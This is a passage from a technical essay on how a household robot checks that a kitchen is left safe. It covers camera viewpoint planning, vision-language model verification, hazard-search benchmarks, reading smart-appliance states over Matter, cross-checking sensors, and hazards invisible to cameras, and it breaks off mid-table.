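The robot should store that preference as an exception that names the object and the place, such as "the bread knife may stay on the board". It would then still report the knife when it sticks out over the edge of the counter. If the resident could only switch off everything labelled "unsafe", doing so would also turn off the alarm for a lit burner.

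## Moving the camera to see what is hidden

When the pasta robot stops at the sink, the pot it put on the counter is between its camera and the burner, and may hide a low flame. The counter hides the floor on its far side, and the cupboard door, if it closed properly, hides the shelves. Some success detectors use several cameras, but these help only if one of them has a clear line of sight.

A model could therefore report correctly that it sees no hazard while the burner is lit. Its report is evidence that no hazard is present only if the hazard would have been visible in the picture. *VB* (2026), a benchmark of questions about photographs, separates "visible" from "present" for this reason. A model can answer that a claim is visibly true or visibly false, and it should abstain when a person couldn't tell from the photograph. A robot can also move its camera.

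### Choosing the next view

Next-best-view planning is roboticists' term for choosing where to look next. *Look as You Leap* (2025) defines it as choosing sensor positions to gain as much information as possible, within limits such as obstacles and the effort of moving. According to *OA-NBV* (2026), a common version divides space into small cubes, keeps a probability that each one is occupied, and picks the view that should reduce the map's uncertainty most. For an end-of-task check, the program can keep a probability for each predicate, such as "the burner is lit", instead of for each cube.

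The usual measure of uncertainty is entropy. If p is the probability that the predicate is true, then

H(p) = −p log₂ p − (1 − p) log₂(1 − p)

This is 1 bit when p is 0.5 and zero when the program is certain either way. The expected information gain of a viewpoint v is the present entropy minus the average entropy after looking from there:

gain(v) = H(p) − sum over results z of [P(z | v) × H(p after z)]

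Here z is a possible result of looking, such as "flame" or "no flame". The program estimates this gain for every viewpoint the robot can reach, subtracts a cost for travel and sends the robot to the best one:

score(v) = gain(v) − λ × distance to v

The constant λ sets how many bits of information the camera must gain per metre of travel. After each look, the program updates p and recalculates the scores.

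The gain from moving the camera depends on whether anything blocks its line of sight. Yildiz and Raja (2026), in *Receding-Horizon Next-Best-View Planning for Highly Occluded Target Perception*, estimate the chance of a clear line by multiplying the probabilities that each cube along that line is empty. If the line from the camera to the burner crosses two cubes that may be occupied, with probabilities 0.5 and 0.4, the chance of a clear line is 0.5 × 0.6 = 0.30.

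The following numbers are illustrative. The pasta robot is at the sink and puts the probability that the burner is still lit at 0.20, so H is 0.72 bits. With a clear view, its model reports a flame 90% of the time when there is one and 5% of the time when there isn't. It would then report "flame" with probability 0.2 × 0.9 + 0.8 × 0.05 = 0.22, which would raise p to 0.82 (H = 0.68). Otherwise it would report "no flame", which would lower p to 0.026 (H = 0.17). A clear view is therefore worth

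0.72 − (0.22 × 0.68 + 0.78 × 0.17) = 0.44 bits

The robot gains no information about the hob from a blocked view, provided it can tell from its depth camera that something is in the way. To get a clear view, it can lean to the left where it stands or walk to the hob.

| | Lean left | Walk to the hob |
|---|---|---|
| Distance | 0.5 m | 2 m |
| Chance of a clear line of sight | 0.30 | 0.95 |
| Expected gain | 0.13 bits | 0.42 bits |
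| Travel cost at 0.1 bits per metre | 0.05 bits | 0.20 bits |
| Score | 0.08 | 0.22 |

The robot walks to the hob. If it sees the whole burner and no flame, p, the probability that the burner is lit, falls from 0.20 to 0.026. If it instead leans left and photographs only the side of the pot, p should stay at 0.20, because the burner is still hidden. A program that classified this photo as a clear view would wrongly lower p to 0.026.

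Entropy doesn't measure danger. If the robot is completely unsure whether the cupboard door is closed, looking at the door could gain a full bit, while looking at a burner with a 1% chance of being lit could gain at most 0.08 bits. An unweighted planner would therefore inspect the door first. Multiplying each gain by a weight for the possible harm corrects this. The travel penalty can be used to rank views of a burner, but it shouldn't determine whether the robot looks at the burner at all. At 0.3 bits per metre, both scores in the table are negative, so the robot would score best by not checking the burner.

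### Planning several moves ahead

A planner that scores one move at a time can undervalue a position that has a poor view but leads to a better one. For example, to see the floor behind the counter, the pasta robot may first have to drive to the end of the counter, where it can see only a thin strip of that floor.

Yildiz and Raja's planner generates ten sequences of three views and scores each sequence. It predicts how each view would change the map, so that the score doesn't count the same information twice. The robot makes only the first move of the highest-scoring sequence, takes a real picture and plans again.

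They tested this with a camera on a robot arm. In one simulation where panels hid a coffee mug, their planner observed 63.8% of the target region after 20 views, while a single-step planner observed 34.2%. Their planner recovered 85.5% of the mug's initially hidden surface, and the single-step planner recovered 7.4%. Extra computation doesn't explain the difference, because a version that looked only one step ahead but considered 30 views at a time observed just 34.5% of the region.

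Planning ahead did not help when the target was easier to see. On a simulated tomato plant hidden only by its own leaves and stems, the single-step planner observed slightly more of the target (95.7% against 92.8%) and moved the camera 0.49 m instead of 1.77 m. With a real mug behind four panels, planning ahead gave 90.2% coverage, compared with 78.6% for the single-step planner. Choosing nearby views at random gave 88.0%, but produced a much less accurate 3D model of the mug. For a burner in an open kitchen, single steps are probably enough. The floor behind the counter is the better case for planning ahead, though none of these tests involved driving a robot around a room.

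A better view may still not show enough. *INSPECT* (Wen, Yang and colleagues, 2026) chooses camera positions for checking whether parts of a machine are present and correctly fitted. It uses recordings of people wearing smart glasses during assembly to learn which changes of view help. The program classes each claim about a part as supported, contradicted or insufficiently shown, and picks a new position without seeing the view from there. On real gearboxes, people rated 34.8% of the claims as fully verifiable from the original view and 41.7% from the chosen one. More than half of the claims still could not be fully verified after the move, so a robot has to judge the new picture as critically as the old one.

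### Five versions of the same question

Oloo, Altaweel and colleagues (2026), in *Robot Planning and Situation Handling with Active Perception*, published in April, let a vision-language model judge the view and choose the next one. Their robot verifies an action's preconditions before acting and its effects afterwards. For each predicate, it takes the following steps:

1. It puts five versions of a yes/no question to the model with the same picture. For a cupboard door, these include "Is the cupboard open?" and "Is the cupboard in an open position?"
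2. It takes the majority answer as the predicate's value.
3. If the answers largely agree, it asks separately whether this view is sufficient, considering whether the object is clearly visible and free from significant occlusion.
4. If the answers conflict or the view is insufficient, the model picks a direction, such as "left", "above" or "closer". The robot moves there and starts again.

The process ends when the model accepts a view or the robot has used all its allowed viewpoints. If the viewpoints run out, the published algorithm returns the latest majority answer as true or false. An end-of-task check should return "cannot tell" instead.

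The researchers ran 100 trials with a real mobile robot on four household tasks, such as cutting a lemon or fetching a plate from a cluttered table. Something unexpected happened in 72 of them, for instance a failed grasp or an object somebody had moved. The system completed 88% of the trials, compared with 76% for OK-Robot and 69% for COWP, two earlier systems. Both differ from the new system in other ways too, and COWP does no motion planning, so the gap doesn't measure how much moving the camera helped.

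A second comparison, closer to that question, tested the model's suggestions against a fixed set of positions around each object. The system needed 4.35 viewpoints on average with the fixed positions and fewer with the model's suggestions. However, the model also decides when a view is sufficient, so the lower count could also come from accepting a view too early.

In simulation, the camera stayed fixed relative to the robot's base, so those tests measure only how well the questions work. The average success rate was 66.5% when checking both preconditions and effects, 53.0% with effects alone and 41.5% with preconditions alone. Concrete questions such as "Is the robot holding the cup?" also worked better than asking whether the last action had succeeded. This supports asking whether there is a flame rather than whether the shutdown succeeded.

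After an action, the algorithm verifies the facts that the action should add, but not those it should delete. In the pasta kitchen, if a programmer described turning off the burner as deleting "burner lit", the robot would never check that the burner was off. The description has to add "burner off" instead. The burner would also need new questions, because the published ones cover whether things are open, held, blocked or in place, but not whether an appliance is on.

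### What agreement leaves open

Asking a model the same question in five wordings can expose an answer that depends on the wording, but not a fault that all five versions share. If a pot hides the flame in the picture, the model may answer all five times that the burner is off. If each answer had an independent 20% chance of being wrong, the majority would be wrong only 6% of the time, and all five would be wrong about once in 3,000 cases. But the answers aren't independent, because they come from one model and one picture.

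Models often repeat an error when asked again. *Too Consistent to Detect* (2025) calls a wrong answer "self-consistent" when a language model gives it in all of 15 further samples, and a vote among such samples can only confirm the error. *From Seeing to Reporting* (2026) found that when a model pointed to the wrong place in an image, a second call to the same model repeated 64% to 83% of the errors, depending on the model. When a different model made the second call, the share of errors repeated fell from 83% to 39% for GPT-6.1 and from 64% to 29% for Sonnet 5.5. Pointing is a different task from reading a burner, but it would be better to put some of the five questions to a second model than to ask the same model every time. The second model would still receive the same picture of the pot.

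A high probability from the model doesn't prove that the camera has an adequate view. *The Visual Insensitivity Gap* (2026) gives six examples in which three models were wrong with a confidence above 0.99. Their answers stayed the same when the relevant part of the picture was removed. These are selected examples, so they show that the error exists but not how common it is.

Asking a separate question about the view is sensible, but the same model answers it. *OneScene-Bench* (2026) tested four vision-language models on questions about images without showing them the images. Three never refused to answer. The fourth, Gemma-4-31B, refused 293 of 300 spatial questions but only 21 of 700 counting questions. *Seeing Isn't Knowing* (2026) tested whether models abstain when an obstruction makes a spatial question unanswerable. No model exceeded 55% on both precision (how many of its abstentions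 were justified) and recall (how many of the unanswerable questions it declined).

Clear instructions may help. *When Robots Should Say "I Don't Know"* (2025), a benchmark on abstaining, includes a prompt that tells the model to abstain if critical evidence is occluded, too small, blurred, cropped out or absent. If the robot knows a fixture's position, geometry is a safer test for occlusion. The program projects the burner ring into the depth image and compares the measured distances with the expected ones. If the ring is 2 m away but the camera measures 1.2 m in that direction, something is in front of it, and the program can reject the view without querying the model.

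### Walking through a home and reporting hazards

A robot can use geometry to check a burner whose position it knows, but not to find a hazard that could be anywhere. *HOMESAFEBENCH* (Gao, Yao and colleagues, 2025) tests whether agents can find such hazards. An agent starts in a simulated room and receives only the view from its own position. At each step it can walk, turn, look up or down, report a hazard, or declare the inspection finished. The five classes of hazard are fire, electric shock, falling objects, tripping and danger to children.

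The main score is F1, which combines precision and recall:

precision = correct reports ÷ all reports

recall = hazards correctly reported ÷ all hazards present

F1 = 2 × precision × recall ÷ (precision + recall)

If a kitchen has five hazards and the robot makes four reports, three of them correct, its precision is 0.75, its recall 0.60 and its F1 0.67. F1 is low if either precision or recall is low, so a robot can't score well by reporting everything or only the one hazard it is sure of.

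In the first version, from September 2025, the best model had an F1 of 10.23%. People who inspected 100 of the rooms scored 75.4% and found 69.5% of the hazards, so some hazards were hard even for people to find. For the current version, a vision-language model examined ten pictures of each proposed hazard and kept it only if the objects were clearly visible and the danger was realistic. The test now has 1,000 tasks in four rooms, each with one to five hazards. A report counts only if both the kind of hazard and the object are right.

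| Model | Precision | Recall | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Seed-2.0-Pro | 41.4 | 29.9 | 34.7 |
| GPT-5.5 | 30.4 | 31.2 | 30.8 |
| GLM-5V-Turbo | 58.9 | 17.8 | 27.3 |
| Qwen3-VL-4B | 47.2 | 11.6 | 18.7 |
| Qwen3-VL-4B, trained on actions | 49.4 | 30.6 | 37.8 |
| Qwen3-VL-4B, trained with CueBack | 58.3 | 37.1 | 45.3 |

The rise from 10% to 35% for models without special training doesn't measure only progress, because the tasks changed as well as the models. The filter probably makes the current test easier than checking a real home, because it removes hazards that a model can't recognise from ten well-placed pictures. Even so, GPT-5.5 missed more than two thirds of the hazards. Every room contains at least one hazard, so the scores don't show how often an agent would raise a false alarm in a safe room.

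An agent can miss a hazard because it never brought it into view or because it didn't recognise it. The two shares multiply:

recall = share of hazards in view × share of those that the agent reports

In the first version, the researchers recorded which hazards came into view. GPT-4o had 49.9% of them in view but reported only 5.9% of all hazards, or about 12% of those it could have seen. At that recognition rate, it would have reported only 12% of all hazards even with perfect exploration, whereas recognising everything in view would have raised the figure to 50%, so recognition was the greater weakness. Gemma3-12B would have reported 34% with perfect exploration and 40% with perfect recognition, so its two weaknesses were about equal. The simulator may count an object as visible even when it is tiny or partly covered, so some apparent recognition failures may be failures to go closer.

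The agents did better when they could move around the room. When they had to stay in a corner and could only rotate, F1 fell for all seven models, and Gemma3-12B's recall dropped from 13.6% to 3.4%. But its precision rose from 8.6% to 19.2%, so moving led to more false reports as well as more real hazards found. In inspections of up to 30 turns, recall grew more and more slowly while precision fell. The agents had no plan for covering the room, and one often repeated a single action.

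CueBack, the training method in the last row of the table, connects searching for hazards with reporting them. GPT-5.5 marks the moment in a recorded inspection when a hazard first becomes visible. The written reasoning in the training example describes a broad search before that moment and a closer inspection of the suspicious place after it. This timing seems to matter, since training on the actions without reasoning gave an F1 of 37.8%.

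One kitchen had a microwave in the walkway and a shirt on the stove. The untrained Qwen3-VL-4B had part of both areas in view but ended its inspection because it had detected no hazards. A version trained with ordinary reasoning reported the microwave, wrongly reported a toaster as a tripping hazard, and missed the shirt. The version trained with CueBack walked up to each hazard and reported both.

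### Opening doors and moving pots

None of the agents in *HomeSafeBench* can open a cupboard or lift anything, and Oloo and colleagues leave such physical inspection to future work. But the pasta robot cannot see behind a closed door, wherever it walks. If a bottle tipped over when the robot took out the pasta, oil may be running along the shelf.

After opening the cupboard door, the robot has to check again that the cupboard is closed. Opening the door also destroys the evidence of whether the robot's first attempt to close it worked, so the robot should photograph the gap beside the door before touching it. A light push is a gentler way to test whether the door is latched, because only an unlatched door will move, perhaps far enough to close.

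Moving a pot is riskier than walking round it, since the pot may be hot or full, and pushing it along the counter could knock off the bread knife. If a resident has put a kettle on the second burner, the robot can lower its camera and look for a flame in the gap underneath. It should lift the kettle only if that fails and the resident has allowed it. The planner can treat such actions as further options, with the expected harm as an extra cost:

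score(action) = weighted gain − travel cost − expected harm

Driving can disturb the scene as well. If the robot rolls through the puddle, it spreads the water and leaves wet tracks. The robot should look at each stretch of floor before driving over it, and look back at the floor its base covered during the cooking.

Wen and colleagues had to separate two kinds of evidence in their recordings, because a claim about a part could sometimes be checked after the person moved their head and sometimes only after they changed the assembly. They excluded changes to the assembly when teaching the robot where to look, because a moving camera can't reproduce them. A household robot should also log whether it revealed something by moving its camera or by moving an object. A picture taken after it has lifted the kettle shows the hob as the robot is leaving it, but not how the kettle stood before, which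 the robot may need to know to put it back. Every touch also makes earlier pictures of that place out of date, so the robot has to take its final picture there after it has finished touching things.

### When to stop looking

The agent that overlooked the shirt stopped because it believed it had finished. A program can base the decision on coverage instead, meaning which places the camera has actually shown. Gao and colleagues use such a condition to build the routes for their training examples. C(v) is the set of hazard locations that an agent can inspect from position v, and a route is complete when the positions on it together cover every hazard in the set D:

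D ⊆ C(v₀) ∪ C(v₁) ∪ … ∪ C(v_T)

A household robot doesn't know where the hazards are, so it can work from a list of places to view: every fixture it has to check, every patch of floor that people walk on, and every worktop. A place counts as covered only if the robot has had a clear view of it since the last action that could have changed it.

A clear view also has to be close enough. In the training routes, the object must fill at least 50 pixels when the agent reports it, a patch about 7 pixels square. That may be enough to spot a shirt on a stove but is far too little to read the angle of a knob, so each kind of place needs its own minimum size.

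A percentage alone is a poor limit. If the robot has seen 95% of a 10 m² floor, the missing half a square metre could be a few slivers along the skirting board or a single patch 70 cm wide behind the counter. Only the patch could hide the puddle. The robot can therefore stop looking when:

- every fixture on the list has a clear, sufficiently close view, taken after the last touch;
- no unseen patch of floor or worktop is wider than a set limit, say 10 cm.

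If new views stop adding coverage, the robot may just be looking in the wrong area. When coverage grows by less than 1.5 percentage points for four views in a row, Yildiz and Raja's planner samples distant positions and moves to the farthest one. The planner is also limited to 20 views. A household robot needs a similar limit so that it doesn't keep trying to inspect places it can't reach.

If the budget runs out first, the program should list the remaining places as "not inspected", for example "floor behind the counter, left end". The resident can look there in a few seconds. Even full coverage doesn't justify a verdict of "safe", because a model can overlook a hazard in view, and some hazards aren't visible from any viewpoint.

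## Asking connected appliances for their own state

If a pot hides the burner but the hob is connected to the home network, the robot can request the hob's state. The reply doesn't depend on light, angle or distance. However, "off" may be only the last command sent, or the hob's state an hour ago.

### From the robot to the hob and back

Matter is a standard that lets appliances from different manufacturers work with the same home hub. A Matter device divides its functions into endpoints, for example one for each compartment of an oven. Each endpoint contains clusters, which group related attributes, commands and events. An attribute is a value that other devices can read, such as whether the hob is on. A query takes five steps:

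1. The robot sends the hub a request for the hob's state.
2. The hub looks up the right endpoint and attribute, here "OnOff".
3. The hub sends a read request to the hob, or uses the last value it received.
4. If the hob receives a request, its software returns the value stored for that attribute.
5. The hub passes the value on to the robot.

The developer documentation of SmartThings, a smart-home platform, includes both ways of getting a water valve's state. A program can read the value once, or subscribe and receive later changes. If nothing changes, the device still sends an empty report from time to time to show that it is working, as Silicon Labs' *Matter Intermittently Connected Devices (ICD)* explains. A battery-powered device can choose how long it stays silent, up to this limit:

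longest silence ≤ max(the device's idle interval, the interval the hub requested)

Suppose the hub requests a report every minute, but a leak sensor uses its one-hour idle interval instead. If the sensor last reported "dry" 50 minutes ago, the floor may still be dry, or the battery may have died 49 minutes ago. The hub can't tell which until the next report is due, so the robot needs the age of the reading as well as its value.

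Reaching a device doesn't guarantee a reading either. A developer's forum post, *Matter subscription fails after some time causing weird state*, describes a device that worked for between a few minutes and 20 hours, then still acknowledged messages but returned no data. A robot should therefore never treat an acknowledgement as confirmation that an appliance is off.

### What each appliance reports

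The details below come from the Connectivity Standards Alliance's *Matter Device Library Specification* (2025), for version 1.4.2 of the standard. The Matter Handbook lists version 1.6, from June 2026, as the latest. All the device types in the table are still in Project CHIP's *List of currently defined spec device types* for 1.6, though individual requirements may have changed.

| Device type | Main reading | What it covers |
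|---|---|---|
| Cooktop | OnOff | The whole hob |
| Cook surface | Temperature setting or measured temperature | One ring of a hob |
| Oven | Temperature setting | One compartment |
| Microwave oven | OperationalState and CountdownTime | Whether it is running, and the time left |
| Water valve | CurrentState; measured flow is optional | One valve |
| Water leak detector | True or false | Water at the sensor |
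| Smoke and carbon monoxide alarm | SmokeState, COState or both | Smoke or gas at the alarm |
| Contact sensor | True or false | Whether a door is closed |

The two true-or-false devices use opposite conventions. A leak detector reports "true" when it detects water, which is a hazard, while the contact sensor on the cupboard reports "true" when the door is closed, as it should be. A program that treated every "true" as a hazard would flag the closed door as a problem.

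A reply of "null" from a valve means that its current state is unknown, according to the documentation of matter.js, a software library for the Matter smart-home standard. Valves can also report faults such as "blocked" and "leaking", but support for these flags is optional. A smoke alarm's report of no smoke is weak evidence that a burner is off, since a clean flame produces hardly any smoke. The alarm may also be in a drawer, which is why Matter 1.6 lets alarms report that they are unmounted.

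Gas hobs have the most restricted interface. According to the specification, the only remote operations allowed for non-induction cooktops in some regions are turning off the whole appliance and reading its temperature setting. A gas hob under these rules has no separate endpoints for its burners, so if a resident is simmering soup on the second burner, the pasta robot receives "on" whether or not the burner it used is out. The remote "off" command would put out the flame under the soup too.

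For safety reasons, every Matter cooktop accepts "off" but not "on" through its on/off cluster. But a program can start some Matter microwaves remotely, and can set the mode and temperature of some ovens, subject to regional rules. Outside Matter, Google's cooktop developer guide, *Smart-Home-Kochfeld*, lists switching cooktops both on and off. A robot with this access could create the hazard it was meant to check for, so permission to read an appliance's state should not automatically include permission to control it.

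### Commanded, cached, believed and measured

A reply of "off" or "closed" can come from four sources. The table shows how a reply from each source can be wrong for a connected hob and for a motorised valve on the pipe to the tap.

| Origin of the reply | "The burner is off", but… | "The valve is closed", but… |
|---|---|---|
| Commanded: the last command sent | The hob was offline and never received it | The valve was offline and never received it |
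| Cached: the last value received | The hob lost its connection before the robot lit the burner | Somebody opened the valve by hand after it went offline |
| Believed: the state the controller expects | The controller assumes that "off" worked, but the gas valve stuck | The motor ran for its usual time, but grit stopped the valve halfway |
| Measured: a sensor reading | The flame sensor detects no flame, but gas is flowing | The flow meter reads zero, but the tap is dripping |

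The robot often can't tell from an appliance's reply how the appliance determined its state. The Matter smart-home standard requires a cooktop to have the OnOff attribute, but doesn't require a particular sensor to set it. One manufacturer might use a switch on the knob and another a flame sensor. If the flame goes out while the valve is open, the cooktop with the knob switch would report "on" and the one with the flame sensor would report "off".

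Software may also temporarily hold the state it expects an appliance to reach. In Apple's *MTRClusterOnOff*, the method that sends "off" accepts expected values and an interval for them. If an app displays the expected value before the appliance confirms it, the robot gets a prediction rather than a confirmed state. Similarly, a temperature setting is weaker evidence than a measured temperature because it shows only the intended value. An OPC Foundation data model for commercial kitchens has separate variables for "ActualTemperature" and "SetTemperature" in each cooking zone.

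An appliance may report a default value when it cannot read its actual state. Matter dishwashers and tumble dryers have a switched-off state called "dead front", in which their software may be unable to read the machine's status. The specification recommends that they then report "Stopped" and "No Error", which a machine would also report if it had checked and found nothing wrong. The robot can tell that these values may be defaults by also reading the OnOff attribute, which is false in this state.

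Manual controls cause another kind of error. Suppose the pasta kitchen has an ordinary lever tap and a motorised valve under the sink. Water runs only if both are open:

water running = valve open AND lever up

Even if the valve correctly reports that it is open, the robot doesn't know whether the tap is running. If the valve is closed, no water can run, but the lever may still be up. The sink would then start filling as soon as somebody opened the valve, perhaps when nobody was in the kitchen. The robot should therefore also look at the lever. A heater with a mechanical switch has the same problem on a smart plug, because turning off the plug stops the heater only until somebody turns the plug back on.

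A robot can avoid some of these errors by requesting a fresh value after its last action and storing it with the time and the type of sensor. The robot also needs a way to record missing answers. For example, a door sensor can return "unavailable" or "unknown" in *SmartBench* (2026), a benchmark that tests language models on unusual device states.

### Power, water flow and temperature

If an appliance doesn't report its state, a separate meter can provide evidence of it. *Multi-Resident Data Association in Smart Homes via MDP Modeling and Behavior Cloning* (2026) describes a home where a smart plug serves as the stove's sensor. The robot needs the plug's power reading, because the plug's "on" status shows only that the socket is live.

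A high power reading is good evidence that an electric appliance is heating, but one low reading doesn't show that it is off. Many electric rings hold a low setting by switching their full power on and off. If a ring heats for 6 seconds in every 20, a reading taken at a random moment has a 70% chance of falling in a pause. The robot has to watch for more than 14 seconds to be sure of seeing the ring draw power. A power meter is almost useless for the pasta robot's gas burner, because the flame gets its energy from the gas.

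A power meter also can't distinguish standby from a paused cycle. A microwave that draws 3 watts may have finished, or somebody may have opened its door with five minutes left, leaving a programme that can still resume. The appliance's own report can show which state it is in. LG's interface documentation, *Cooktop*, lists separate values for standby, cooking, pause and lock in each cooking zone, though the supported features vary by model and country.

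A flow meter on the main water pipe can't distinguish a running kitchen tap from a dishwasher that is filling. A meter on the tap's own pipe avoids this problem but can still miss a drip. One 0.05 ml drop every two seconds amounts to 1.5 ml a minute, and a meter that only registers flows of at least half a litre a minute needs more than 300 times that to detect anything.

The meter reading also doesn't show whether the water went down the drain or onto the floor. A leak detector may detect the puddle, but only if the water reaches it. A detector under the sink will correctly report no water there, even if there is a puddle a metre away.

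Temperature sensors respond late. Suppose an oven at 200°C is switched off in a 20°C kitchen and cools according to

T = 20 + 180 × e^(−t/60)

where t is the time in minutes. After two minutes it is still at about 194°C. If its thermostat normally lets the temperature vary between 190°C and 210°C, this reading is also what a working oven would give. Only after about three and a half minutes does it fall below 190°C. Even then, somebody may simply have opened the door, so the robot has to see the temperature keep falling.

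### Checking a reported event against other sensors

Researchers in smart-home security have studied the closely related problem of telling whether an event reported by a device really happened. A report may be false because a sensor is faulty or an attacker has faked it. PEEVES, Birnbach and colleagues' 2019 work on physical event verification, checks these reports against other sensors in the home. Its dataset combines events from 12 devices with measurements from 48 sensors, according to *IoTMonitor* (2022), which reused it.

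When a device reports an event at time t, *IoTMonitor* checks for the expected sensor readings between t and t + w, where w is the length of the time window. For a tap that closes, the expected reading would be a drop in flow. The program keeps the event if it finds the readings and discards the event if it doesn't.

A robot would need to know how often the filter discards a real event or keeps a false one. *IoTMonitor*'s results can't show this because the paper used 24 hours of data to look for devices that are important to an attacker, and worked only with events that had passed the filter.

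If the window is too short, a slow sensor won't respond in time, but if it is too long, an unrelated change may seem to confirm the event. Suppose a dishwasher stops drawing water six times an hour, and the only flow meter is on the main pipe. With a 60-second window, there is about a 10% chance that one of these stops will look like the kitchen tap closing. With a 5-second window, the chance is below 1%.

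*Checking is Believing* (2018), a study of attacks on computer-controlled equipment, describes three ways to verify an event. A program can repeat the check on the same device, compare the result with nearby sensors, or compare it with a physical model. For an oven, this would mean reading its state again, checking its power use, or testing whether it cools as the model predicts. Repeating the reading can correct a momentary error, but a stuck sensor will return the same wrong reading.

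To compare different sensors, the program has to know which ones should respond. *Discovering IoT Physical Channel Vulnerabilities* (2021) models how 24 commands, such as turning on a heater, affect temperature, humidity, light, sound, motion and smoke. Its model of a sound sensor is a threshold:

reading = 1 if the sound level at the sensor is above the threshold, otherwise 0

If a running tap produces 45 decibels at a sensor with a threshold of 50, the sensor gives the same reading whether the tap is on or off, so that reading is no evidence that the robot closed the tap.

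The order of events can reveal a faulty sensor too. *A Personalised Formal Verification Framework for Monitoring Activities of Daily Living* (2025) describes a system for older adults who live alone. In one participant's home, the only way from the bedroom to the bathroom is through the corridor, so the system uses this rule:

bedroom motion ∧ F(bathroom motion) → (¬bathroom motion U corridor motion)

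The symbol U means "until". If somebody moves in the bedroom and later in the bathroom, the bathroom sensor must not trigger until the corridor sensor has triggered. A violation suggests that a sensor has failed.

The pasta robot could test its sensors in a similar way, by comparing their readings with what it did while cooking. When it filled the pot, the flow meter should have shown running water. When it lit the burner, a connected hob should have changed from "off" to "on", unless another burner was already lit. If the hob reported "off" while the pasta was boiling, the robot can't rely on an "off" report at the end.

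The robot can also watch a meter reading while it acts. If the flow drops to zero as the robot pushes down a tap's lever, the water was almost certainly coming from that tap, even if the meter is on the main pipe. Likewise, a fall of 1,800 watts as the robot turns a knob on an electric hob links that knob to the ring that was heating. The studies above did not test this method, but it needs only a subscription to the meter's readings and accurate timing.

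### Robots, old appliances and permission

No robot system published in 2025 or 2026 appears to query a home's appliances as an end-of-task check. The closest is *HomeLoop*, in which a simulated robot has to find out what caused a smoke alarm or a wet leak sensor. A robot leaving the kitchen would have to query the appliances even though no alarm had gone off, and nobody seems to have measured how often the replies would be wrong.

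Many homes also have little to query. An old gas hob has no network connection, so the pasta robot would have to inspect its knob and flame with a camera. A resident can add a contact sensor to the cupboard door, a flow meter to the pipe and a leak detector beside the sink, but none of these shows whether the burner is lit or the stool is in the walkway.

The resident has to authorise the robot before it can query anything. matter-smarthome's *Matter 1.6* explains that, until recently, each device had to grant access to each additional smart-home system. Version 1.6 adds Joint Fabric, which lets several authorised controllers use the same devices without setting each one up again. This is convenient for a robot, but it may also give it access to devices unrelated to its work.

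Readings that seem harmless can reveal a lot about the people in a home. The sensors in *Multi-Resident Data Association in Smart Homes via MDP Modeling and Behavior Cloning* include pressure mats on chairs and contact sensors on the fridge and the medicine cabinet, and the study's purpose is to work out which resident caused each event. A cooking robot doesn't need the medicine cabinet's history. For most end-of-task checks, it needs only the current state of the fixtures it used and a short record from the time it was working. It can delete that record once the resident no longer needs it.

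## Hazards that a camera cannot show

A glass hob that was on a minute ago looks like one that nobody has used all day, and air containing carbon monoxide looks like clean air. When a safe kitchen and a dangerous one produce the same pictures, a better visual model or viewpoint doesn't help, so the robot needs another kind of evidence.

### Two states with the same picture

Let H mean that a hazard is present, p the probability of H before the robot looks, and x all the pictures it then takes. If the hazard leaves no visible trace, these pictures are equally likely with and without it:

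P(x | H) = P(x | not H)

Bayes' rule gives the probability of a hazard after the robot has looked:

P(H | x) = P(x | H) × p ÷ [P(x | H) × p + P(x | not H) × (1 − p)]

The two likelihoods are equal, so they cancel, which leaves p ÷ (p + 1 − p) = p. If the chance of a gas leak was 2% before the robot looked, it is still 2% afterwards.

Now suppose that a model answers "hazard" to a share q of such pictures. It receives the same pictures in both states, so it catches a share q of the hazards and correctly passes a share 1 − q of the safe states:

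balanced accuracy = ½ × [q + (1 − q)] = 0.50

This holds for every q. A different prompt, threshold or training set can change q, but that only exchanges misses for false alarms.

*HEARTH* (Su, Li and colleagues, 2026) recreated this situation in a simulator. A robot had to pick the right one of two identical cups, one hot and one at room temperature, or of two identical cans, one iced and one at room temperature. With colour images alone, it completed 35% of 40 attempts. With an added temperature image, it completed 75%, and in the failures that the researchers inspected, it had chosen the right object but handled it too slowly. A robot that chose at random but handled objects as well as the one with temperature images would complete about 0.5 × 75% = 37.5%. This is close to the measured 35%, so the colour images seem not to have helped the robot choose.

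The argument doesn't imply that a visual model must always be wrong about such hazards, because p can depend on more than the picture. If the robot's log shows that the hob was on five minutes ago, the glass is almost certainly hot, and a model that receives the log entry can answer correctly. Let c be this context. If the pictures are still equally likely either way once c is known, then

P(H | x, c) = P(H | c)

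and all of the improvement comes from the log. Over many evenings, a rule such as "hot if used in the last half hour" could score far above 0.50, but it would score the same with the camera switched off.

The argument also fails if the hazard leaves an indirect trace, such as steam or a warning light. But a weak trace barely changes the probability of a hazard. If a picture is 1.1 times as likely with a gas leak as without one, seeing it raises the probability of a leak only from 2% to about 2.2%.

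### Why the pictures match

| Reason | Examples | Evidence that could help |
|---|---|---|
| No visible signal | Unburned gas, carbon monoxide, a hot glass hob | Gas sensor, thermal camera, contact thermometer |
| Hidden place | A leak behind a cabinet | Microphones, radar, touch, a later visit |
| Past event | Raw-meat juice wiped from a board | The record of actions |
| Later event | Food left out to spoil, a battery that will overheat | The record of times, a later visit |

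Gas, heat and a hidden leak are present in the kitchen when the robot stops, so a suitable sensor could detect them. The wiped board may still carry bacteria, but a household robot has no sensor for them and must rely on the board's history. If the battery is still cool, there is nothing to detect yet.

### Heat

AskManual's *How long does the cooktop surface stay hot*, citing a Bosch manual, gives up to 25 to 30 minutes for the surface of one electric hob. A simple cooling curve shows what that means. If a ring starts at 300°C in a 20°C kitchen, then

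T = 20 + 280 × e^(−t/15)

with t in minutes gives 164°C after ten minutes and 65°C after about 27. Samsung warns that ceramic cooktops may cool more slowly with cookware left on them, so the robot should move the pot.

Many glass hobs have a light that shows this heat. Which?'s *ceramic hob pros and cons* still calls ceramic hobs a poor choice where children could touch them. The light goes out below about 65°C in the manual on ManualsLib's *Cooking tips*, and below 60°C in one on ManualsOnline. Glass just below these temperatures can still burn skin that rests on it. The light may also rely on an estimate, since a patent document from the European Patent Office describes hobs that estimate the surface temperature, sometimes with the help of a timer. The ManualsLib manual also warns against touching the cooking zones after a power failure, presumably because the light may then be off while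 the glass is hot. The light is therefore good evidence of heat when it is on, but weaker evidence of a cool surface when it is off.

A thermal camera measures the infrared radiation that surfaces give off. One reading can show that a ring is hot, but the robot needs a second, later reading to tell whether it is still on. In the example above, the ring cools by 18°C in the first minute after it is switched off, while a ring that is still on stays hot. As with power readings, the robot has to watch for longer than one pause in the ring's heating cycle.

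*ThermoAct* (Son, Ko and colleagues, 2026) tested a thermal camera on a real robot arm, with ten attempts at each step. The comparison robot had a colour camera instead.

| Step | Successes with thermal camera | Successes with colour only |
|---|---|---|
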